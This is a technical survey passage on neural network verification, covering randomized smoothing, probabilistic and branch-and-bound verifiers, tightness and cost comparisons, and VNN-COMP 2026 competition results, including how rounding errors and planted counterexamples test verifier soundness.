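Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by certifying a different classifier built from it. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to predict after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if f predicts the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g's prediction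 stays the same within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. If the two probabilities are all that is known about f, no larger ball is certifiable.

The formula is a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the probability of a class under noise centred at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. This bound follows from the noise, so it doesn't have to be computed from the weights as in other methods. The gap between two classes' values of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives the radius R.

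The labels from g can differ from those of f. Suppose f labels an input "safe" if S < 2.6, and σ = 1. At (1.25, 0), S is 2.5, so f labels the input "safe", but about 51% of its noisy copies have S ≥ 2.6, so g labels it "unsafe". At the origin, f labels 88% of noisy copies "safe", which gives g a certified radius of about 1.17. The disc of that radius does not reach the corners of the input square, so the certificate does not cover the whole square for g, and it gives no guarantee about f.

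For a real network, the probabilities must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A, with p_B set to 1 − p_A. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all the copies agree, the largest certifiable radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000.

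Because sampling uses only the network's predictions, the method works for any architecture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. ImageNet contains full-size photographs, which other certified methods could not yet handle. Each certificate took 110 seconds. The base network has to classify noisy images well, so they trained it on noisy images.

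*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only ℓ2 balls. Researchers have developed variants for other shapes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

### Proving that most inputs are safe

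A verifier can also keep the network fixed and allow a small share of inputs to fail. Given a random input X and a threshold η, it decides whether the margin is positive with probability at least η. For example, S is not below 1.9 everywhere on the square, but if the inputs are uniformly distributed there, it is below 1.9 with probability about 97.4%.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses linear bounds and neuron splits to decide whether the margin is positive with probability at least η. If a linear function never exceeds the margin, the probability that the function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the margin is positive. A linear function that never falls below the margin gives an upper bound. The verifier splits on a neuron, bounds the probability in each branch, and adds the bounds across branches. It stops when the total lower bound reaches η or the total upper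 bound falls below η.

For the original property, S < 2.6, with η = 0.95 and uniform inputs, the backward pass shows that the margin is at least 0.6 − x1, which is positive with probability 0.8. This is below η, so the verifier splits on z1. The branch with z1 < 0 is safe and contributes 0.5. On the other branch, the margin is at least 1.6 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is positive except in a small triangle near the corner (1, 1), so this branch contributes about 0.473. The total is about 0.973, which exceeds η, so the verifier needs only two leaves instead of the three needed to prove the property for every input.

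Wang and Tsiotras tested Gaussian noise around correctly classified images, with η = 0.95 and a two-minute limit. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, BaB-prob resolved 93% of the queries when it split neurons in layer order. PROVEN, which uses linear bounds without splitting, resolved 20%, and PV, which splits inputs, resolved 10%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, PV resolved 92% and BaB-prob 48%.

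BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it computes the branch probabilities exactly. In its experiments it estimated them by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Sampling the network directly is another option. If 135 random inputs all satisfy the property, then with 99.9% confidence it holds with probability at least η = 0.95. The main experiments compared BaB-prob only with analytical methods, so they do not show when it is better than direct sampling.

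### Which results belong in one column

The guarantees differ in the classifier they describe, the inputs they cover and the chance that a certificate is false.

| Method | Classifier | Inputs covered | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bounds, relaxations, branch and bound | The network | Every input in the ball | None, apart from rounding errors |
| Randomized smoothing | The smoothed classifier | Every input in an ℓ2 ball | At most a chosen α |
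| BaB-prob with exact probabilities | The network | At least a share η of random inputs | None, apart from rounding errors |
| BaB-prob with sampling, or direct sampling | The network | At least a share η of random inputs | At most a chosen level |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Results from the methods in the first row can share a column if they use the same norm, radius and test images. Smoothing results need a separate column even at the same ℓ2 radius, and Cohen and colleagues call theirs "approximate" certified accuracy. BaB-prob's success rates count the queries settled either way, and a positive answer at η = 0.95 still allows up to 5% of the noisy inputs to fail, so these rates are not certified accuracies.

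## How can guarantees and costs be compared in one framework?

Several schemes for classifying verifiers already exist, but each leaves out part of what separates one verifier from another. Liu and colleagues sort methods by three ingredients. Reachability methods compute the set of values that can leave each layer. Optimisation methods treat the network as a list of constraints and look for an input that breaks the property. Search methods explore parts of the input space or combinations of neuron states, usually with help from reachability or optimisation. These ingredients give five categories:

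| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reachability | AI2 |
| Primal optimisation | MIPVerify |
| Dual optimisation | The duals of Dvijotham and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter |
| Search with reachability | ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin |
| Search with optimisation | Reluplex, Planet, BaB |

A verification method's category partly determines what it returns. A reachability method usually returns a set of outputs, a primal method returns a counterexample or the largest safe radius, and a dual method returns only a verdict.

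Methods with identical bounds can fall into different categories. Fast-Lin counts as a search method because it finds the largest safe radius by binary search, although its bounds match those of Wong and Kolter's backward pass. Liu and colleagues also compared bounds on two networks with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Their version of AI2 with zonotopes gave the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's pass, a match they found surprising and did not explain. The bounds match because both methods enclose each ReLU between the same two parallel lines. Neurify's bounds were looser in these tests, although Salman and colleagues report that Neurify and Fast-Lin give the same numbers. The implementations probably differ, so a method's bounds can't be determined from its name alone.

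The branch-and-bound scheme of Bunel and colleagues describes a verifier by its search order, splitting rule and bounding methods. This works well for exact verifiers of piecewise linear networks. Their comparison leaves out smooth activations and methods that can end without an answer. The layerwise framework of Salman and colleagues compares incomplete verifiers and allows smooth activations, but it excludes exact verifiers, semidefinite relaxations, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing.

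*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) covers nearly all of these methods. It separates complete from incomplete verifiers, then deterministic from probabilistic ones, and gives each family a time complexity and a rank for tightness. For ordinary networks, the ranking from loosest to tightest is Lipschitz bounds, intervals, zonotopes, linear bounds, linear programs, semidefinite programs, multi-neuron relaxations and complete methods. The ranking rests partly on benchmark results, so it describes what usually happens, and several parts of it do not hold for all networks.

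### Six choices that describe a verifier

Combining these schemes gives six questions to ask about any verifier. None of the four works uses this exact list.

1. How does it represent sets of values?
2. How does it relax the activations?
3. How does it solve the relaxed problem?
4. How does it split the problem, if at all?
5. What does a positive answer guarantee, and does the verifier always reach an answer?
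6. What does it cost?

In the table below, the network has m hidden layers of n neurons each, k of its neurons are unstable, and the verifier relaxes neurons together in groups of g. The operation counts omit constant factors.

| Method | Sets | Activations | Solver | Splits | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Boxes | Intervals | Forward pass | None | Sound | m·n² operations |
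| DeepZ | Zonotopes | Two parallel lines | Forward pass | None | Sound | m²·n³ operations |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | Linear bounds | Two lines, with a rule for the lower slope | Backward passes | None | Sound | m²·n³ operations |
| α-CROWN | Linear bounds | Two lines, with a free lower slope | Backward passes and gradient steps | None | Sound | Up to CROWN's cost at every step |
| Triangle LP | One polytope | Triangles | LP solver or dual method | None | Sound | Two LPs per hidden neuron |
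| OptC2V | One polytope | Hull over each neuron's inputs | LPs with cutting planes | None | Sound | Several LPs per bound |
| kPoly | One polytope | Joint hull for each group | LP solver | None | Sound | Up to 2^g pieces per group, then LPs |
| SDP | Matrix of products | Quadratic equations | SDP solver | None | Sound | One large SDP per margin |
| Product of norms | Balls | Slope of at most 1 | Matrix norms | None | Sound | One computation per network |
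| Randomized smoothing | None | None | Sampling | None | Covers the smoothed classifier, with a small chance of error | About 100,000 forward passes per image |
| ReluVal | Boxes and linear bounds | Constants at most unstable neurons | Forward passes | Inputs | Sound; complete if the smallest margin isn't 0 | One pass per box |
| MIPVerify | One polytope | Triangles | MIP solver | Neurons | Sound and complete | Up to 2^k leaves, with an LP for each |
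| β-CROWN | Linear bounds | Two lines, with a free lower slope | Backward passes with a multiplier per split | Neurons | Sound and complete | Up to 2^k leaves, with tuned passes for each |

The table makes some closely related methods easier to recognise. MIPVerify and β-CROWN, for example, differ mainly in their solvers. Both split neurons, and their relaxations are equally tight when β-CROWN uses the best slopes. The middle columns are almost empty for randomized smoothing because it never analyses the network's layers.

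A fair description of a verifier names both the method that bounds its hidden layers and the method that bounds its output, because one entry per column can hide a difference between them. Salman and colleagues, for example, tested a verifier that solves the triangle LP exactly for the output but takes its hidden-layer bounds from Wong and Kolter's faster pass. In their work on Lagrangian decomposition, Bunel and colleagues point out that bounding the hidden layers requires solving two LPs for every neuron, one layer at a time. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes the usual compromise, which is to bound the hidden layers with a fast pass and use the tighter relaxation only for the output.

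Papers also define "complete" differently. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it always finds the sign of the margin, while Mao and colleagues require exact bounds in every case. Completeness can depend on the stopping rule as well. Liu and colleagues list BaB as incomplete, and their version stops when its upper and lower bounds are within a chosen distance of each other, which may be too early to settle a property with a very small margin.

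Many of the guarantees in the table also assume exact arithmetic, although DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding errors. The *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues cites findings by Zombori and colleagues and by Jia and Rinard that rounding errors make some complete verifiers unsound and that an adversary can exploit this to fool them.

### Which methods are provably tighter

The next table compares methods in pairs. It assumes a ReLU network, a box of inputs, the same pre-activation bounds l and u for both methods, no split constraints, and a solver that reaches the optimum. "At least as tight" means one method is never looser than the other. "Not comparable" means each method is tighter in some cases. S is the output of the two-neuron example, and "max" is the larger of two inputs in [0, 1], computed as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

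| Methods | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ and Fast-Lin | Equal | They use the same parallel lines |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | Equal | They use the same lines and slope rule |
| Triangle LP, its dual and the dual of the original problem | Equal | Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 of Salman and colleagues |
| Triangle LP and linear bounds with the best slopes | Equal | The best slopes solve the LP's dual |
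| Triangle LP and linear bounds with other slopes | LP at least as tight | The two lines enclose the triangle |
| Triangle LP and IBP | LP at least as tight | IBP's box encloses the triangle |
| IBP and the product of ℓ∞ norms | IBP at least as tight | Induction over the layers |
| IBP and Fast-Lin | Not comparable | S lies in [0, 4] for IBP and [−1, 3] for Fast-Lin |
| CROWN and Fast-Lin | Not comparable | Lower bounds on S are −2 and −1; on S − 2·x1 they are 0 and −1 |
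| k-ReLU and triangle LP | k-ReLU at least as tight | The joint hull lies inside the triangles |
| Hull over a neuron's inputs and triangle LP | Hull at least as tight, if l and u come from intervals | The hull lies inside the triangle |
| k-ReLU and hull over inputs | Not comparable | Upper bounds on S − x1 are 1 and 2; on max they are 1.5 and 1 |
| SDP and triangle LP | Not comparable | Upper bounds on S are 2.41 and 3; for one ReLU with l = −1, u = 3 and input 0, they are 0.87 and 0.75 |
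| SDP and k-ReLU | Not comparable | Upper bounds on S are 2.41 and 2; on max they are 1.21 and 1.5 |
| Exact value and hull of a whole layer | Exact value at least as tight, and strictly tighter on some networks | Theorem 3.3 of Mao and colleagues |

Suppose IBP's interval for every neuron in a layer stays within r of that neuron's value at the centre of the ball. After multiplying by W, this distance is at most r times W's ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU can't increase it. By induction, IBP's final bound is at least as close to the central value as the bound from the product of these norms. This doesn't hold for every ball. When the inputs of the two-neuron example fill a disc instead of a square, the product of ℓ2 norms gives the exact bound of 2, and IBP's bound is looser.

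Several rows contradict the *SoK* ranking. The paper ranks linear bounds above zonotopes, in a footnote, whenever both use the same hidden bounds. This is true if the linear bounds use the best slopes, because the zonotope's slope is one of the options. But CROWN's slope rule gives a lower bound of −2 on S, which is looser than the zonotope's −1. The ranking also puts multi-neuron relaxations above semidefinite ones, but on max the SDP is tighter than k-ReLU.

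The SDP's result on max comes from averaging two equally weighted points, (1.21, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.21). Each input exceeds its limit of 1 at one of the points, but the SDP allows this because it requires x² ≤ x only on average, and each input and its square both average about 0.85. The ReLU's output is correct at both points, so all of the error comes from the input range. k-ReLU keeps the inputs within their range, but its error comes from the ReLU, because with only one unstable neuron it reduces to the triangle relaxation.

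We can know that one method is at least as tight as another without knowing how large the gap is. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the gap between the triangle and the hull over a neuron's inputs can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, suppose a ReLU receives the sum of n inputs, each in [−1, 1], with n even. When half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, the sum is 0. The triangle then allows an output of up to n/2, while the hull allows only 0 because this point is a corner of the input box, where the hull always equals the function.

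### Conditions that can reverse a ranking

The most important condition is that both methods use the same pre-activation bounds. For the extra neuron T = ReLU(S − 1) in the two-neuron example, an LP that takes the neuron's range from IBP gives only T ≤ 2.25, while backward passes alone give T ≤ 2. Backward passes are the looser solver, but they give the tighter result here because they start from better pre-activation bounds.

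*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) states that α-CROWN matches the convex relaxation barrier but cannot break it. For given hidden bounds, however, α-CROWN matches the barrier only when its gradient steps reach the best slopes. The paper focuses on the hidden layers, using optimisation to make their bounds as tight as possible.

Tighter hidden bounds always help the triangle LP, because they shrink its triangles, but they can loosen CROWN's final bound. In the two-neuron example, suppose a verifier uses the loose lower limit l = −2.1 for both neurons, with u = 2. Because |l| is larger than u, CROWN's rule sets the lower slopes to 0, which gives S ≥ 0. With the exact limit, l = −2, the rule sets the slopes to 1 and the bound drops to S ≥ −2. A verifier can avoid this loss by keeping the better of the two results.

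The hull over a neuron's inputs can likewise lose to the triangle if l and u come from a backward pass instead of intervals.

A comparison can also mislead if the verifiers receive different forms of the same problem. One tool may simplify the network first, or bound the margin between scores directly instead of bounding each score. For ℓ2 perturbations, the results depend heavily on whether a method works with the ball itself or encloses it in a box. Chiu and colleagues prove that SDP-CROWN gives the tightest possible linear bound for a single layer of ReLUs over a ball centred at 0. Methods that use a box generally cannot match this bound.

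### Time and memory for one bound

As before, the network has m hidden layers of n neurons each. The table leaves out constant factors and the memory for the weights, which every method needs.

| Computation | Time | Numbers in memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | m·n² | n |
| One backward pass with known hidden bounds | m·n² | m·n |
| Backward passes for every hidden neuron | m²·n³ | n² + m·n |
| Zonotope | m²·n³ | m·n² |
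| LPs for every hidden neuron | 2·m·n LPs | m·n variables in the largest LP |
| Standard SDP solver | (m·n)³ per step | (m·n)² |

For a network with five layers of 1,000 neurons each, IBP and a single backward pass each take about 5 million operations. Bounding every hidden neuron with backward passes takes about 25 billion, or 5,000 times as many. The LP approach requires solving about 10,000 LPs. The SDP's matrix has 25 million entries, and each step of a standard solver takes about 125 billion operations.

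The *SoK* survey gives a lower figure, m·n³, for zonotopes and linear bounds. This figure covers the computation in a backward pass for all the neurons in one layer, and the total over all layers grows with the square of the depth.

Branch-and-bound verifiers often compute the hidden bounds once and reuse them, because a new bound on the output then takes one pass per subproblem instead of thousands.

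Some of the trade-off between time and tightness is unavoidable. Li and colleagues' survey reports that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can certify at least a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. A fast verifier can still certify a radius close to the true one on particular networks, especially those trained to encourage tight bounds.

### When a looser bound is faster overall

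For a verifier that splits the problem, the time for one bound is only part of the cost. Roughly,

total time = preparation + (number of subproblems × time for each) / number processed at once.

Preparation time includes computing the initial hidden-layer bounds, and the time for each subproblem includes choosing the next split. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the same trade-off: a tighter relaxation takes longer to compute but can avoid unnecessary splits. It favours rough bounds for the hidden layers and a tighter bound for the output, because the verifier uses only the output bound to determine whether it can discard a subproblem. This is a sensible default, but loose hidden bounds also loosen the output bound.

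If preparation is short, a tighter bound that takes r times as long to compute saves time only when it reduces the number of subproblems by more than a factor of r. In a balanced tree, eliminating one level of splits halves the number of leaves, so a bound that takes 100 times as long must eliminate about seven levels, since 2⁷ = 128. Parallel hardware can raise this requirement. If a GPU processes 1,000 subproblems at once with the faster bound, while a CPU processes ten with the tighter one, the tighter bound must eliminate about 14 levels.

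Which method is faster changes with the size of the problem. In the two-neuron example, IBP proves that S stays below 2.6 after cutting the range of x2 into quarters, which takes seven subproblems: the whole square, two halves and four quarters. Linear bounds with neuron splits take five subproblems, three of which are leaves. IBP is therefore faster here if a linear bound takes more than 7/5 = 1.4 times as long as an interval bound.

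With ten copies of the network side by side, each with its own two inputs, the verifier must prove that the ten outputs add up to less than 26. Linear bounds give 3 for each copy before it is split and 2 afterwards. The verifier has to split five copies, since 5·2 + 5·3 = 25, and the tree has 3⁵ = 243 leaves, or 485 subproblems in total. IBP gives 3 for a copy after one cut of x2 and 2.5 after a second, so it has to cut every copy once and nine of them a second time. This produces 2¹⁹ = 524,288 leaves and about a million subproblems. With these splits, IBP is faster only if a linear bound takes more than about 2,160 times as long as an IBP bound. A joint hull for each copy proves the property without any splits, so it is faster than linear bounds if it takes less than 485 times as long as one linear-bound subproblem.

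The calculation assumes that splitting eventually makes the bound tight enough, but whether it does depends on the kind of split. With neuron splits, IBP never proves even the single-copy property. When both neurons are on, it still adds their separate maxima of 2 and gets 4, because it doesn't track that both depend on x2, even after their states are fixed. No number of subproblems is then enough, however quickly IBP bounds each one.

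### The two-neuron example side by side

The last table lists the upper bounds on S beside the bounds on max. Proving that S < 2.6 requires an upper bound on S below 2.6. The true maxima of S and max are 2 and 1, respectively.

| Method | Upper bound on S | Proves S < 2.6? | Upper bound on max |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | No | 2 |
| Linear bounds | 3 | No | 1.5 |
| Triangle LP | 3 | No | 1.5 |
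| SDP | 2.414 | Yes | 1.207 |
| Joint hull (k-ReLU) | 2 | Yes | 1.5 |
| Hull over each neuron's inputs | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | 2, with three leaves | Yes | 1, with two leaves |

The column for S can't serve as a general ranking, because the joint hull is tighter than the SDP there but looser in the column for max. Linear bounds and the LP tie in both columns only because these upper bounds never use a ReLU's lower line. They differ on the lower bound for S − x1, where the LP gives 0 and CROWN gives −1.

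## What do experimental comparisons of verifiers show?

Researchers run verifiers against each other because operation counts don't show which one will settle the most properties of real networks. The main comparison is the annual VNN-COMP competition, whose seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,278.6. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

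### How the competition scores a tool

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. All networks are in the ONNX file format, and all properties are in the VNN-LIB format. Each VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the verifier has to find an input that fits the description or prove that none exists.

The organisers run every tool on Amazon servers. Each team chooses one of three machine types of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer cores. The organisers adjust the time limits for start-up times, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026.

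A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. There is no bonus for speed. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reported a counterexample has to produce it. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

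The penalty discourages guessing. A guess that is right with probability p gains points on average only when 10p exceeds 150·(1 − p), which requires p above 93.75%. But a tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below 0, so once its total is negative, further wrong answers don't lower the score. Agate, an early-stage tool, collected −97,530 points on one benchmark, which counted as 0.

The table covers the seven tools that the 2025 report ranked and two newcomers. The 2025 scores come from Kaulen and colleagues.

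| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs, 2026 | Counterexamples, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
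| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The number of regular benchmarks grew from 16 to 24 between the two years, so the scores are not directly comparable. In both years, the organisers said that the best tools use linear bound propagation on GPUs inside a branch-and-bound search. α,β-CROWN fits this description, and Vibecheck combines similar bounds with zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. PyRAT came third in both years using zonotopes.

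Small score differences can decide a verifier's rank. On safenlp, a set of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 instances correctly but got 86 wrong, and the penalty for those errors reduced its score there to 0. Without that penalty, it would have gained 89.2 points and passed PyRAT by about one point.

### What a single ranking hides

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, compares verifiers on 79 networks. (NNV here means neural network verification, not the tool of that name.) The leading verifiers complemented one another, and none was consistently best. The chapter finds the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN did about equally well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

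The chapter uses two further measures because a count of solved instances can't show this. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves. Its Shapley value is the number of solved instances it adds when the tools join the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This is equivalent to dividing the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it.

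Suppose there are ten instances and three tools:

| Tool | Instances solved | Number solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 8 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 to 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

C ranks last by number of instances solved, but it is the only tool whose removal would reduce the total solved by the three. Running A and C side by side solves all ten instances, while A and B together solve eight. Marginal contribution is also flawed, since it gives A and B no credit merely because they duplicate each other. The Shapley value avoids this flaw.

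Neither measure accounts for computing resources. Running two tools at once takes twice the hardware, so a fair test would also give a single tool twice the resources.

In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 regular instances unsolved, so all the other tools together could add at most 209. On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38, so α,β-CROWN missed at least one. But at least on the competition's benchmarks, other tools can now add much less to α,β-CROWN than the Leiden results would suggest.

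Larger differences remain in speed. On the first ACAS Xu query, nnenum took 0.99 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37. On another query that both proved, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.26.

A tool that does well on one benchmark can also do poorly on a similar one. PyRAT settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries but only 8 of the 80 in lsnc_relu, which concerns the stability of a drone controller. Both benchmarks use small, fully connected ReLU networks with five or six inputs. Anyone choosing a verifier for a particular task should therefore test several on that task.

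### Counterexamples on the boundary

Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on one input, but the result can depend on the order of the operations because computers round numbers.

In the two-neuron example, the property S ≤ 2 is true with a margin of exactly 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.25·2⁻²⁴ (about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸), 32-bit arithmetic rounds z1 = 1 + x2 to 1 + 2⁻²³ and z2 = 1 − x2 to 1 − 2⁻²⁴. Subtracting the two ReLU outputs from 2 in turn gives a margin of −2⁻²⁴, or about −6 × 10⁻⁸, which looks like a counterexample. Adding the outputs first gives 2 after rounding, so the margin is 0.

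In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it. Under the other scoring, inputs that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation also counted.

This tiny tolerance lowered NNV's score from 796.4 to 697.3 and raised nnenum's from 740.3 to 740.8, so nnenum moved ahead of NNV into fifth place. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same, but SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 because 382 more of its claims that a property held now contradicted an accepted counterexample.

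SobolBox is especially exposed to error because it doesn't prove that a property holds. It estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and local optimisation, and answers that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. In 2026, SobolBox still earned the full 100 points on two benchmarks, the same as α,β-CROWN.

The tolerance also changed the scoring of 19 of NNV's answers, 18 of CORA's, 12 of NeuralSAT's and 2 of PyRAT's from right to wrong. These answers may still be correct. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input x1 = 1 counts as a counterexample to S ≤ 2 even though the property is true, so a verifier that correctly proves it would receive a penalty.

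For 2026, the organisers changed the rule to require that a counterexample's input satisfy the input constraints exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, as happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark outside the main ranking. The benchmark has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples, and no tool received a penalty. Since 34 + 17 exceeds 50, α,β-CROWN must have claimed to prove at least one property that Vibecheck claimed to disprove, and at least one that PyRAT claimed to disprove.

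The count of wrong answers also combines different kinds of failure. Agate had 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Most of NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safenlp were probably counterexamples that failed the stricter check, not false proofs. Added to its 573 accepted counterexamples, they make 659, almost the 662 that the two leading tools found.

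### Rounding errors in proofs

Rounding errors can also make a proof false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with planted backdoors. β-CROWN with branch and bound wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy. GCP-CROWN wrongly reported 97 of 100 images as safe and stopped with an error on the other three. Both are sound and complete in theory, but their implementations store the coefficients of the linear bounds as floating-point numbers and ignore rounding errors.

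These results show that a verifier's implementation can produce false proofs even when its algorithm has been proved sound. They don't show how often this happens on ordinary networks, because the tested networks were designed to mislead verifiers.

Outward rounding, which PyRAT offers on CPUs, accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations. But correct bounds on a network's exact output can still fail for the deployed network, whose calculations are also rounded. In the example above, the exact margin for S ≤ 2 is 0, but one order of operations in 32-bit arithmetic gives −6 × 10⁻⁸. To cover the deployed network, the verifier would have to account for that network's number format and order of operations, or for all possible ones.

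Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this purpose. They can handle floating-point types directly but do not scale well to large networks.

For most image classifiers, errors of this size matter only when the margin is extremely small. A verifier could allow for ordinary rounding errors by requiring a margin of, say, 0.001 instead of 0, but this would not be enough for a network that someone has built to amplify those errors.

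### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

The competition cannot check a proof if only one tool reports it and nobody finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

A similar result appeared on the same benchmark in 2026, when ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN came next with 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed every instance for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT's claim may be right, but there is reason to doubt it, since ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The claim also affected the ranking. Scores are scaled to the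 best tool's result, so α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points because of it, out of the 56 by which it missed a perfect score.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this problem by building networks whose counterexamples they know in advance:

1. For half of the images, choose a random perturbation within the allowed radius and a random wrong class.
2. Train the network to predict the wrong class at that point, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
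3. At the same time, train on adversarial examples so that the network is correct almost everywhere else. Reuse perturbations from several recent rounds, because training only on the newest ones undoes earlier progress.
4. Run a stronger attack, and discard every instance where it finds a counterexample or where the planted point isn't one.

The other half of the images have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. The full set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

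VNN-COMP 2026 used a version with 60 instances. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples only with a standard PGD attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. The best tools can therefore now find many counterexamples that a simple attack misses. However, α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer, which reduced its score on the benchmark to 83.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers because it is built from logical formulas. It encodes 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, each as a network with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

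Such tests can reveal bugs, but a verifier that passes them may still have some. The tests cover only a few architectures, so a fault in the code for another type of layer would go unnoticed.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can produce a proof that a separate, simpler program checks, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this to Marabou. The proof is a tree with the same splits as the search, and each leaf includes numbers that the checker uses to confirm that the leaf contains no counterexample.

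For the two-neuron example, the proof that no input gives S ≥ 2.6 has the same three leaves as the branch-and-bound search:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then S = y2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 = x1/2 − x2/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives S ≤ 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then S = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives S ≤ 2.
- If both are at least 0, then S = 2·x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives S ≤ 2.

The proof stores the multipliers (1/2 and 1/2, then 1 and 1, then 2), so the checker doesn't have to find them. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, adds up the inequalities using the multipliers, and compares the result with 2.6. The proof must also justify the range [−2, 2] for z2, because the upper line in the first leaf depends on it.

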